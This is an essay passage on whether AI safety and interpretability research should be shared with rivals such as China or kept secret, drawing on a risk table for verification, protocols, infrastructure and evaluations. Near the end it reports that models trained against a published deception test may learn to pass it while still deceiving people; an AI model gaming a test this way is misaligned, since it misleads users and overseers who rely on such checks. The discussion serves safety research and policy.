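Secrecy is one end of a range, and working with the rival is the other. Bucknall and colleagues examined how risky such cooperation would be in four areas of technical safety research. Verification covers ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much compute went into training it. Protocols are agreed procedures and best practices. Infrastructure means shared computers and software, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do. They rated each area for four risks:

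| Area | Advances AI capabilities worldwide | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for sabotage or misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

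They conclude that verification and protocols are the best areas for cooperation. Western and Chinese scientists meeting in Venice had also singled out verification. The US and Chinese governments have cooperated much less. They held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Interpretability isn't one of the four areas, but some of the reasoning applies to it. Bucknall and colleagues warn that certain kinds of verification could reveal properties of a model that its developers didn't know about, which could help a rival. They propose checking only claims that all parties already know, and compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with sensors of a fixed resolution. That remedy doesn't work for interpretability research, which aims to discover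 what nobody knows yet. By this reasoning, joint interpretability research would be riskier than joint verification. It might be about as risky as sharing software for safety research. They say such software could also help developers build stronger models, but not by much, because so much of it already exists.

They also describe how, in the early 1960s, the United States deliberately shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for the devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. An accident would have harmed both countries, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. A method for detecting that a model is deceiving its users could be similar, if it revealed little about how to build the model.

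### Which findings would be worth withholding?

A finding about one model's weights is rarely worth hiding. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) studied the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 300 short texts. Much of the sink depended on the query bias, a set of learned numbers that the model adds to every query. Setting these numbers to zero drastically weakened the sink. Llama models form sinks without this bias, so the explanation doesn't apply to them. The position of a super weight is more useful to someone compressing that model, but a rival who has the weights can find it with a single prompt. Hobbhahn and Chan's lowest class of risk includes papers that describe one more circuit.

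Withholding such findings would still make it harder for developers to work out why pruning had damaged a model. Faumi and Sumanathilaka could show how pruning made GPT-2 choose the wrong name only because earlier researchers had published which 26 attention heads the model uses to choose the right one. Without that earlier work, a developer would see a worse score and not know why.

Interpretability tools have done less for efficiency than one might expect. A pseudonymous blogger published the logit lens in 2020, and DeepSeek used it mainly to explain Engram once the design existed. *Patchscopes* treats the logit lens and several other methods as special cases of one general procedure, which makes it easier to invent new methods. A developer could use that procedure to debug a model, and an outside auditor could use it to look for dangerous behaviour. Secrecy would hurt the auditor more,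 since a large developer can build its own tools. It would also make the tools worse, because such software improves when many people use it and report problems.

A better reason to keep some tools secret is unrelated to chips. Hobbhahn and Chan point out that if developers train their models against a published test for deception, the models may learn to pass it while still deceiving people in ways the test doesn't cover. They recommend holding some tests back. American developers could misuse a published test this way as easily as Chinese developers could.

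General facts about transformers, which include every finding in the table above, have been the most useful for efficiency. They are also what other safety researchers most need to build on, and the hardest to hide, because rivals can find the same facts in any open model. Secrecy would make more sense for a general fact with a very large effect, such as the tenfold saving that Hobbhahn and Chan imagined from superposition. Even a few months' delay would then be worth something, and showing the finding to a few trusted people first would have little downside. If only a laboratory with a very large number of chips could make such a discovery, it would probably happen inside a leading company, which would have commercial reasons to keep it secret regardless of government policy.
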